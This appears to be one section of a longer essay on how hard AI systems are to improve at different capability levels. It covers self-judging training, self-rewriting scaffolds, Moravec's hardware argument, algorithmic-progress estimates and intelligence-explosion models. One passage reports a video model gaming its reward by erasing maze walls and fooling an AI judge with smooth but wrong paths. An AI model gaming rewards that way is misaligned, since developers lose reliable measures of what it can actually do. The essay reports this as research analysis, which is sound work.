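A model that judges its own answers might approve 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If it starts at 30% accuracy, 63% of the approved answers are right. If it starts at 1%, only 4% are, so it would train mostly on wrong answers even though its judgement is just as good. A weak model's judgement will often be worse. If it approves right and wrong answers equally often, the approved answers will be no more accurate than the full set, whatever its starting accuracy.

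Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mainly on school and competition mathematics, with 128 answers to each question. The smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, had a gap of zero or less under nearly every way of asking for a judgement, although they got a fair number of answers right. In larger models the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least for the more reliable ways of asking. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that compute.

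The gap in percentage points showed no such trend. In one comparison within the Qwen-2 family, the best combination of judging methods improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points and a 72-billion-parameter model by 3.7 points, presumably because the larger model had fewer wrong answers to remove. So whether small models benefit less depends partly on the unit of measurement, as it did with ImageNet. In the same comparison, a 0.5-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points under one method, so the paper's heading "Small Models can not Self-improve" is too strong.

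The results on sudoku are clearer. A person can check a filled 4-by-4 grid in seconds, but a Qwen-2 model with 7 billion parameters, which solved 2.1% of the puzzles, did no better when it checked its own answers and selected among them. The 72-billion version solved 8.8%, and selection added 17 percentage points, nearly tripling its accuracy. Song and colleagues think this is because training text contains plenty of checked mathematics but little checked sudoku, so models have to check the grids by reasoning, which the smaller ones cannot do.

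Size does not always help, though. On trivia questions the gap was below one point for every model, even the largest, probably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise the right answer either. The gains also ran out quickly when Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and training on school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

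### Why self-correction runs out

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model training on its own answers receives no new information from outside, but can shift probability towards answers that it already rates highly and seldom produces. They call this sharpening. In the simplest version, the model's rating of an answer is the probability it assigns to the whole text. They sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one, which often beat the standard method of choosing the likeliest next piece of text each time.

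Sharpening has a price that depends on the starting model. Let y* be the answer the model considers most probable for a question x, and π(y*|x) the probability that it produces that answer. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

C = average over questions of 1 / π(y*|x)

C is 10 if the model produces its favoured answer once in ten attempts, and a million if it does so once in a million. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities provably needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to C. This is close to the number of attempts needed for a first success in reinforcement learning, which is 1/s. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes avoid this requirement, but the proof needs further assumptions about the kind of model.

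Even when sharpening takes little compute, it is harmful if the model favours a wrong answer. The model in the earlier example gives the right option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 40% and a wrong option 45%. If it sharpened itself, it would become more confident in the wrong option. Reinforcement learning with an outside checker could easily improve the model, because two attempts in five would already earn a reward. At the same level of ability, a model can therefore be easy to improve with a checker but impossible to improve without one.

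### Is there a threshold?

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two kinds of training directly. The group, mostly at Google, trained Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters on knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from what they say. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

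In the basic version, the model wrote several solutions and judged each several times. Training then favoured solutions the model had mostly approved over ones it had mostly rejected. In a second version, the model also criticised and revised its solutions. For comparison, Qi and colleagues repeated the basic training with the correct answers in place of the model's verdicts.

| Puzzles solved (%) | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion |
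|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| Own verdicts, best setting | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Own verdicts and revision | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing from its own judgments, and it ended up worse in three of the four settings. When it revised its work, it often turned right solutions into wrong ones. The middle model got about 70% of the gain that correct answers would have given it, and the largest got nearly 90%. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-improvement requires a minimum ability, roughly 30% starting accuracy on these puzzles.

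The evidence for a threshold at 30% is weak. One model started at 8% and the next at 31%, so a threshold could lie anywhere in between, or the benefit could grow gradually. The smallest model may also have had almost no ability to build on. A puzzle with n people has 2ⁿ possible answers, so blind guessing would solve about 7% of puzzles on average across sizes from two to eight people. The model solved 7.8%. If most of its right answers were lucky guesses, the reasoning behind them was no better than the reasoning behind its wrong answers, and a judge had little basis for choosing between them.

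Yet correct answers helped even the smallest model. Its score rose by 60% relative to where it started, compared with 50% for the middle model and 13% for the largest. The gain came almost entirely from small puzzles. Its score rose from 21% to 33% on puzzles with two or three people, where a guess is right fairly often, but stayed at about 1% on puzzles with six to eight. So the smallest model was not especially hard to improve as long as the right answers came from outside.

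The results for the middle and largest models fit the sharpening account reasonably well. Qi and colleagues found that training a model on its own verdicts made a single attempt more likely to be right, but barely changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right. The model became more consistent at what it could already do occasionally.

Qi and colleagues cite three methods from 2025, R-Zero, INTUITOR and EMPO, which between them improved much smaller models, with as few as 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, without outside answers. They suggest that the effect may depend heavily on the subject and the model family. That seems right, and it counts against any threshold stated as a number of parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained on a lot of mathematics can have well over the minimum ability needed to improve on school problems, and Song and colleagues found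 a clear gap in one such model. The method also matters. INTUITOR uses the model's confidence as the reward, so the model doesn't have to give an accurate explicit judgment of its own work.

A threshold in starting accuracy is more plausible. Testing this would require a series of models, or one model at many stages of training, with starting accuracies on a single task spread evenly across the range.

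### Models that rewrite their own scaffold

A model can also improve the program around it without changing its own parameters. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They began with an improver, a short scaffold that takes code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for better versions of the code, and returns the highest-scoring version. Since the improver is itself code, they then ran it on itself.

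This requires a score for improvers. If an improver I uses language model L to turn a starting solution s into a better one, and u is the scoring function for the task, then the improver's own score is the average

û(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

An improver is good, in other words, if the solutions that it produces are good. Each round's improver writes the next one.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten binary digits. Each string has a label indicating whether a hidden selection of its digits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. The code has to predict the labels of new strings. Average performance on new instances of the puzzle improved over one to three rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but got worse with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. One of the improvers that GPT-4 had written also beat the original on five new tasks, although one of these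 was a version of the same puzzle with no wrong labels. It scored 75% on a standard logic problem called 3-SAT, compared with 21% for the original, but gained less than two points on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

The weaker models probably failed because they wrote poor improvers, and since each improver writes the next one, their flaws carried over into later rounds. The lack of a reliable judge can't alone explain the failure, because the scoring function ran the code and measured the results. Zelikman and colleagues add that an improver that is better at ordinary tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

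Results from three models on one main task are weak evidence for a threshold. If there was a threshold, it was low by human standards, since METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon at only 4 minutes. A system can evidently make useful changes to a short scaffold even if it is far less capable than professional programmers. Speeding up the research that produces new models is a much harder test.

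### Getting past the barrier

The simplest remedy for zero reward is to add easier problems. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard networks with an equal number of networks with five branches and paths of five points, the ordinary group method, unchanged, learned to solve both kinds. A model trained only on the medium-sized networks solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the skill carried over.

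Some kinds of easy problems did not help the model learn to solve the hard ones. When the easy problems had two branches of five points each, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten branches. When they had five branches of two points each, the model could read the answer off the list of links, so it never learned to turn back from a wrong branch. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

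Predicting which easy problems will develop the right skill is hard, but a developer may not have to. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of network in equal parts, the model learned to solve the hard ones. The order of the training problems can also matter, at least when a model judges its own work. In the knights-and-knaves study, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.8% when it trained first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five, but about 41% when it trained on all of them together.

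A program can generate networks and logic puzzles at every level of difficulty. But for many kinds of real work, nobody has a graded series of tasks that starts with something a weak model can do. Building one takes effort, which any estimate of recalcitrance should include.

Partial credit is another remedy, because attempts that all fail can still earn different rewards. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Wan-R1*, 2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter video model to solve mazes by generating videos of a ball rolling to the exit. Rewarding only perfect paths helped little, because few attempts produced one. Rewarding the share of the path that the ball completed before its first mistake worked much better.

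Even with partial credit, the video model needed some initial ability. The original model got 7% to 13% of the path right on average but almost never produced a perfect path, and applying reinforcement learning to it directly gave poor results. Liu and colleagues first had to train it on demonstrations of solved mazes. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of perfect paths from 33% to 61% on regular mazes and from 4% to 31% on a box-pushing game, but on mazes with curved paths it fell from 57% to 48%.

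A finer reward also gives the model more ways to score well without solving the task. The video model could do so by making walls disappear halfway through the film, so Liu and colleagues added a reward for leaving the maze unchanged. They also tried replacing the checking program with a second AI model that scored the films. This second model could not follow the maze and gave plenty of reward that had little to do with solving it, so the video model learned to show the ball moving smoothly along the wrong path.

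Developers can also use more computing power to generate more attempts per problem. If the success rate is one in a thousand, going from 16 attempts to 1,600 raises the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 80%. If the success rate is one in a million, the chance with 1,600 attempts is still only 0.16%. A hundredfold increase in computing power is therefore enough to start training in the first case but nearly useless in the second.

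## Methods that pay off only with enough computing power

More computing power can make a training run work when it would otherwise never get started, and it can also determine whether a method is worth using. An idea that doesn't help on the computers of its day may help a great deal on later ones, so a researcher who tries it too early has good reason to drop it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do. He used this to explain much of AI's early history, arguing that the computers available to AI researchers hardly got faster for thirty years.

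### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In the late 1950s the few AI centres had some of the world's largest computers, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. The field had little money and a growing number of research groups, so it bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. A 1-MIPS computer cost $100,000 in the early 1980s and about $10,000 a few years later. The power available to a single program did not start doubling every year until after 1990, and it reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

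The best method depended on the computer's speed. At 1 MIPS, researchers got their best results in computer vision from carefully hand-written programs. At 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples did better. Software for reading printed text changed in a similar way. At 10 MIPS it relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS it could learn unusual typefaces from samples. Someone who tested machine learning on a 1975 computer would probably have concluded, correctly for that computer, that hand-written rules were better.

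To estimate how far there was to go, Moravec compared robot vision with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so a machine with human abilities would need

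1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec expected home computers to get there before 2030.

Moravec checked the estimate of the human brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess power was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of the estimate for the whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support for the estimate, because one-third or one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

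The history of chess programs is better evidence. Computer companies wanted the publicity, so chess was one of the few parts of AI that kept access to the largest machines. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, helped by a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. As Moravec's argument predicts, progress continued in a field where the hardware kept improving. But chess also drew talented programmers and chip designers, so hardware was not the only difference between chess and other parts of AI.

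### Would fewer researchers with bigger machines have gone faster?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether, if the typical researcher's computer set the pace of AI progress, the field could have sped up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. If the most powerful machine available to anyone set the pace instead, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had had much more than 1 MIPS.

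Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. Some laboratories did get a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it for his robot program, compared with 20 on his desktop computer. Giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have raised those sites' computing power a hundredfold, a lead of about seven years. He guessed that the political fallout would also have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that this would still have been worthwhile by Moravec's own logic, and those sites would indeed still have had ten times as much computing power.

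Moravec then worked out a simple model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, computing power per dollar doubles annually, and AI with full human abilities needs 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, the hardware is ready in year 20. If the field fires seven eighths of them and gives the rest machines eight times as powerful, it is ready in year 17. With only ten researchers, each using a $10 million supercomputer, it is ready in year 14. But those ten would have to make all the discoveries themselves, and Moravec did not believe they could, because AI takes a lot of trial and error and some luck.

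So his considered view was milder than his opening claim. He thought computing power had been the main limit at the time, but that a field with plenty of it would have run into other limits. Hanson called the model a start but said it still needed a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on both machines and people.

The dates also depend on the estimated requirement of 100 million MIPS. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, preferred to count neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would lower the requirement to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. His second method, based on signals between groups of cells in the cortex, gave 10 billion MIPS. The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, but with computing power doubling every year, the resulting dates differ by about 13 years.

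### Techniques that made small language models worse

The same pattern appeared in language models, where researchers could test one technique on several sizes of model at once. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) studied instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. They used about 60 sets of tasks and tested each model only on kinds of task left out of its tuning. Tuning substantially improved models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. The tuned 137-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests when neither was given examples. They suggested that the tuning tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

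*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which has the same first author, reports a similar threshold for a technique that involves no training. The technique puts a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Across three model families, ranging from 350 million to 540 billion parameters, it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

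Compounding errors may explain why written reasoning hurts weak models but helps strong ones. A model that often gets single steps wrong will seldom complete a correct chain, and may do better by answering straight away from a familiar pattern. Consistent with this, written reasoning helped very little or did harm on single-step problems. When Wei and colleagues had the model print a row of dots instead of reasoning, or explain itself only after answering, it did no better than usual, so the gains came from writing out the steps before answering.

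In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences between a model's answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that this training also made smaller models do worse on a wide range of tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no examples and equally well when given a few. An earlier study from the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), likewise found that the benefits of modest interventions to make a model helpful and honest grew with its size.

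### Which of these thresholds have moved

The threshold at which step-by-step reasoning pays off has fallen considerably. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found that the thinking versions stayed accurate on long sums where versions that answered directly did not. Developers now train models to reason in writing, often on the output of stronger models, instead of relying on a few examples in the prompt. Better training text probably helped too. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey, suggested that the threshold might depend on the quality of this text as well as on model size, and cited signs that training on computer code lowered it.

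Part of the fall in the threshold comes from measuring it in parameters. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3 but has roughly a ninth of the parameters. The parameter count at the threshold can therefore fall even if the computing power used for training does not.

Instruction tuning has probably become useful at smaller sizes as well. Developers now release instruction-tuned models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the model that failed on the star-shaped networks. This evidence is weaker, because the 2021 experiment measured ability on unfamiliar kinds of task, which a model can lose while still following familiar instructions well. The evidence for human feedback is weaker still, because the small models that gained from reinforcement learning on puzzles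 learned from correct answers rather than people's preferences.

### How much of the gain in efficiency depends on scale

These three techniques might be exceptions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the general progress in training language models also pays off only with enough computing power. They measured efficiency gains. If a new method needs a tenth as many arithmetic operations as an old one to train a model to a given loss, the gain is tenfold. Ho and other researchers had estimated in 2024, from hundreds of published models, that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold.

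Gundlach and colleagues started with a tiny transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped its modern parts for older ones, one at a time. Most parts mattered little. Moving the step that rescales signals inside the network gave a gain of a factor of 1.87, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed the result by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

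The group then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, all below 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss achieved with C operations:

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

No model can reach a loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer has a larger exponent than the LSTM, so its loss falls faster and its advantage widens as computing power grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as many to reach 4.4. A transformer with older parts had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, which suggests that the modern parts help by about the same factor at every scale.

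At the low end, the two curves cross at about 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be the better network. This is a rough guide, because the crossing lies far below the computing budgets the group used for the fit. A 1-MIPS machine would take about four months to perform 10¹³ instructions. So even if somebody had thought of the transformer during Moravec's thirty years, tests on the computers of that period might have shown no improvement.

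Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves upwards to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling (a better division of computing power between model size and amount of text) contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Because these factors multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain.

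For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would predict over ten years. That is roughly 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold at the 2023 budget. Both gains came from the same researchers and ideas, and so from the same effort, but that effort doubled efficiency about 4.3 times for the small model and 11.7 times for the large one. Recalcitrance, measured as effort per doubling, was therefore nearly three times as high at the small scale.

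That conclusion depends on extrapolating from experiments whose computing budgets were about five orders of magnitude smaller than those of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% narrower or wider than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curve is held to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent far less time tuning LSTMs than transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The factor for Chinchilla scaling assumes that developers used to divide their budgets as an earlier formula recommended, but for many models nobody knows whether they did. The experiments leave out better training text and everything that happens after pretraining.

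Gundlach and colleagues probably understate the role of scale by assuming a constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with the computing budget, one estimating 7-fold at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. Still, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes too far in treating it as conclusively shown that past progress favoured large scales. The evidence for that direction is good, but the size of the effect is not well established.

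### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models directly, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but also varied the training text. They combined the publicly known model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. These gains seem to overlap here too, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but their joint figure of 1.57-fold a year amounts to only 15-fold over six years.

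In vision, where the record is longer, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computing power needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also cite an older survey by Grace, who found that in chess, Go and several other fields, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. Grace regarded those figures as optimistic, because people tend to measure problems where progress is fast.

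The yearly rates for Hernandez and Brown and for small models in the table are calculated from the totals.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and other researchers, 2024 | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at the 2023 budget | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models with 10¹⁶ operations | about 1.3× |
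| Patel and Han | Language models with 10¹⁹ operations, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | about 1.7× |
| Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, including after pretraining | 10× |

The rates for small budgets and modest targets are all below the rates for large ones, which fits the idea that progress depends on scale. But the rates cover different tasks and years, and the uncertainty is large. Ho's 80% range for his best guess runs from 2× to 50×. He also accepts that a criticism by Parker Whitfill is potentially devastating to the 2024 estimate. That estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If they did not, the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

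Similar rates of progress can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is true of three published rates of about 3× to 4× a year that seem to confirm one another. One is the falling cost of running a model, which the essay attributes mostly to distillation.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

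### Was hardware really the limit?

Hanson's second objection to Moravec was that the fields where progress had followed computing power were a misleading selection. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they saw that these needed fast machines. They worked instead on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, which a faster processor does not supply. Moravec partly conceded the point, answering that human intuition needs both enormous computing power and enormous amounts of accumulated knowledge.

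Language models have since weakened the distinction between knowledge and computing power. They acquire much of their knowledge by training on text, so developers can turn computing power into knowledge once they have a suitable method and enough text. Computing power alone supplied neither. Given the transformer's 352-fold advantage, better hardware without a new design would have left developers far behind where they were in 2023.

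Hardware can also go unused for lack of ideas. Patel and Han think that the main contribution of research on model designs was to make large amounts of computing power usable, since big training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Moravec had an early version of this problem with the Connection Machine, whose 4,096 processors did the work of two desktop computers. So the objection that hardware was necessary but not sufficient is right, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that work on certain good ideas produces little while machines are too small.

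Those ideas are also hard to recognise. A new method usually competes with an old one that people have spent years tuning, and a poor first implementation can hide a small advantage. Forethought observes that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's computing budgets. On a small machine, the same transformer might lose, and its inventor would have no reason to try it on a bigger one. More computing power therefore helps researchers find better methods faster, as well as increasing the gains from those methods.

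But small models have improved quickly in recent years, which is evidence against any general rule that they are hard to improve. Ho compares the 2025 model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, from 2020. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and he infers a gain of 2× to 5× a year. This challenges Gundlach and colleagues less than it seems to, because a model with GPT-3's training budget is small only in its number of parameters. The 12-fold gain from better text is a stronger challenge, because Patel and Han found it at 10¹⁹ operations and the LSTM experiments did not include it.

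Choosing training text carefully may even work best on small models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb almost any text and does worse if strict selection leaves too little to train on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps when computing power is limited, but that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many other innovations also look good in small experiments and disappoint in large ones.

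## How much a system contributes to its own improvement

Better methods and more computing power both come from people, at least while AI systems are weak. A more capable system can add to this effort by doing part of the research itself. If its contribution becomes large, progress below human level will look slow compared with later progress, even if each gain takes the same total effort.

### From atomic piles to the crossover

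The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared minds with atomic piles, an early name for nuclear reactors. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance can keep growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. He wondered whether a machine could be supercritical, but did not claim the comparison was a convincing argument.

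If each idea leads to m further ideas on average, and m is below 1, one idea from outside leads to

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

ideas in total, counting the first. The total is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9, and at m = 1 it has no limit. So a subcritical machine can be useful, but it stops producing ideas soon after people stop supplying them.

Turing also estimated how much work people would need to do. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years might write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker way, so he proposed writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. People would still do nearly all the work, since they would teach each version, judge it and decide what to change.

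John von Neumann had a similar idea in the late 1940s about machines that build machines. He thought that a machine with too few parts could build only simpler machines, while one with enough parts could build machines as complex as itself or more so. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) suggests that language models are still below such a threshold because they cannot form a complete description of their own workings. It seems doubtful that AI research requires such a description, because human developers have improved language models for years without one.

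The best-known version of the argument is from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". That conclusion holds only if the better designs improve the system's intelligence enough. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the central question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence a system gains by using what it has to improve itself.

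Bostrom's crossover requires much less than Good's machine, since the system only has to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. Let c be the effort that people supply and kI the effort of a system with intelligence I. The speed of improvement is then

dI/dt = (c + kI) / R

where R is recalcitrance. The system's share of the effort is kI / (c + kI), which reaches one half when I = c/k.

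Suppose the crossover is at 100 points of intelligence, c and R stay constant, and people working alone would gain 10 points a year. A system starting from zero would then progress as follows.

| Gain in points | Years needed | System's share of effort at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 100 to 200 | 4.1 | 67% |
| 200 to 300 | 2.9 | 75% |
| 900 to 1,000 | 1.0 | 91% |

The system's help makes little difference at first, saving about 17 days out of a year over the first 10 points. Later stretches go much faster because the system helps more. Recalcitrance is the same throughout, so in Bostrom's terms weak systems are no harder to improve. A forecaster who counted only people's work might conclude otherwise, because the first 100 points took more than twice as much of it as the third 100.

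In reality c is not constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. Each doubling of human effort doubles the intelligence needed for the crossover, so rapid hiring both speeds up progress and postpones the crossover.

### Why partial help adds little

The equation also assumes that an hour of the system's work can replace an hour of anyone's. A weak system can usually do only some of the tasks in a research project, and the others still take as long as before. If a fraction f of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, then

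speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

The formula is the same as for a subcritical pile. Automating a tenth of the work makes research 1.1 times as fast, automating half makes it twice as fast, and automating nine tenths makes it 10 times as fast. If AI takes over another tenth of the work every year, research speeds up by 11% in the first year and by 100% in the ninth.

AI help takes time, because the system has to run and people have to check what it did. If AI makes half the work four times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.6, instead of the 2 it would be if that half took no time. But researchers can rearrange their work around whatever has become quick to do, for example by writing many more small test programs, and the formula doesn't account for this.

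Partial automation can also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a training process whose total computation is the sum of two necessary parts. If each part uses half the computation and AI can improve only one of them, the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Some programs are also close to a natural limit, such as one that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can at most double its speed. A forecaster who saw the first doubling could easily overestimate later progress.

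### When self-improvement sustains itself

A system past the crossover could do nearly all the research on itself and still improve more and more slowly, if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) of the research organisation Forethought examined what would happen if AI could do everything that AI researchers do and the number of computers stayed fixed. Better software would let those computers run more or better automated researchers, who would find further improvements faster. But researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. For progress to accelerate, they argue, each doubling of research effort must more than double the software's efficiency.

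*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a standard model of this kind, from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much research speeds up when labour is added, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, L grows in proportion to A. In suitable units, the growth rate of A is then A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8, 6 and 4 months when β is 0.5, and 24, 48 and 96 months when β is 2.

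To find out which case is realistic, Eth and Davidson compared the speed of software progress in several areas of computing with the growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program of a given quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the research effort grew, so full automation could plausibly lead to acceleration.

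In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that ideas nearly always become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, but this took far more research effort over time because the industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

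The chip example supports his case less well than it seems to. At that pace, capacity doubles about 21 times in forty-three years, while an eighteen-fold increase in effort is only about 4 doublings. Chip research therefore produced around five doublings of capacity for every doubling of effort, well above what Eth and Davidson's condition requires. Chips were not doing the research, so their progress didn't take off by itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up while each improvement takes more work, provided the capacity to do the work grows fast enough.

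Thorstad has a better argument about how long such growth can last. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. World population also seemed to be on such a curve for much of the twentieth century, and in one famous model it became infinite in 2026, but growth slowed instead. Thorstad also doubts that doubling computing capacity doubles intelligence in any useful sense. The same doubt applies to software. If an AI program becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers, but if they all lack the same skill, the additional ones may add very little.

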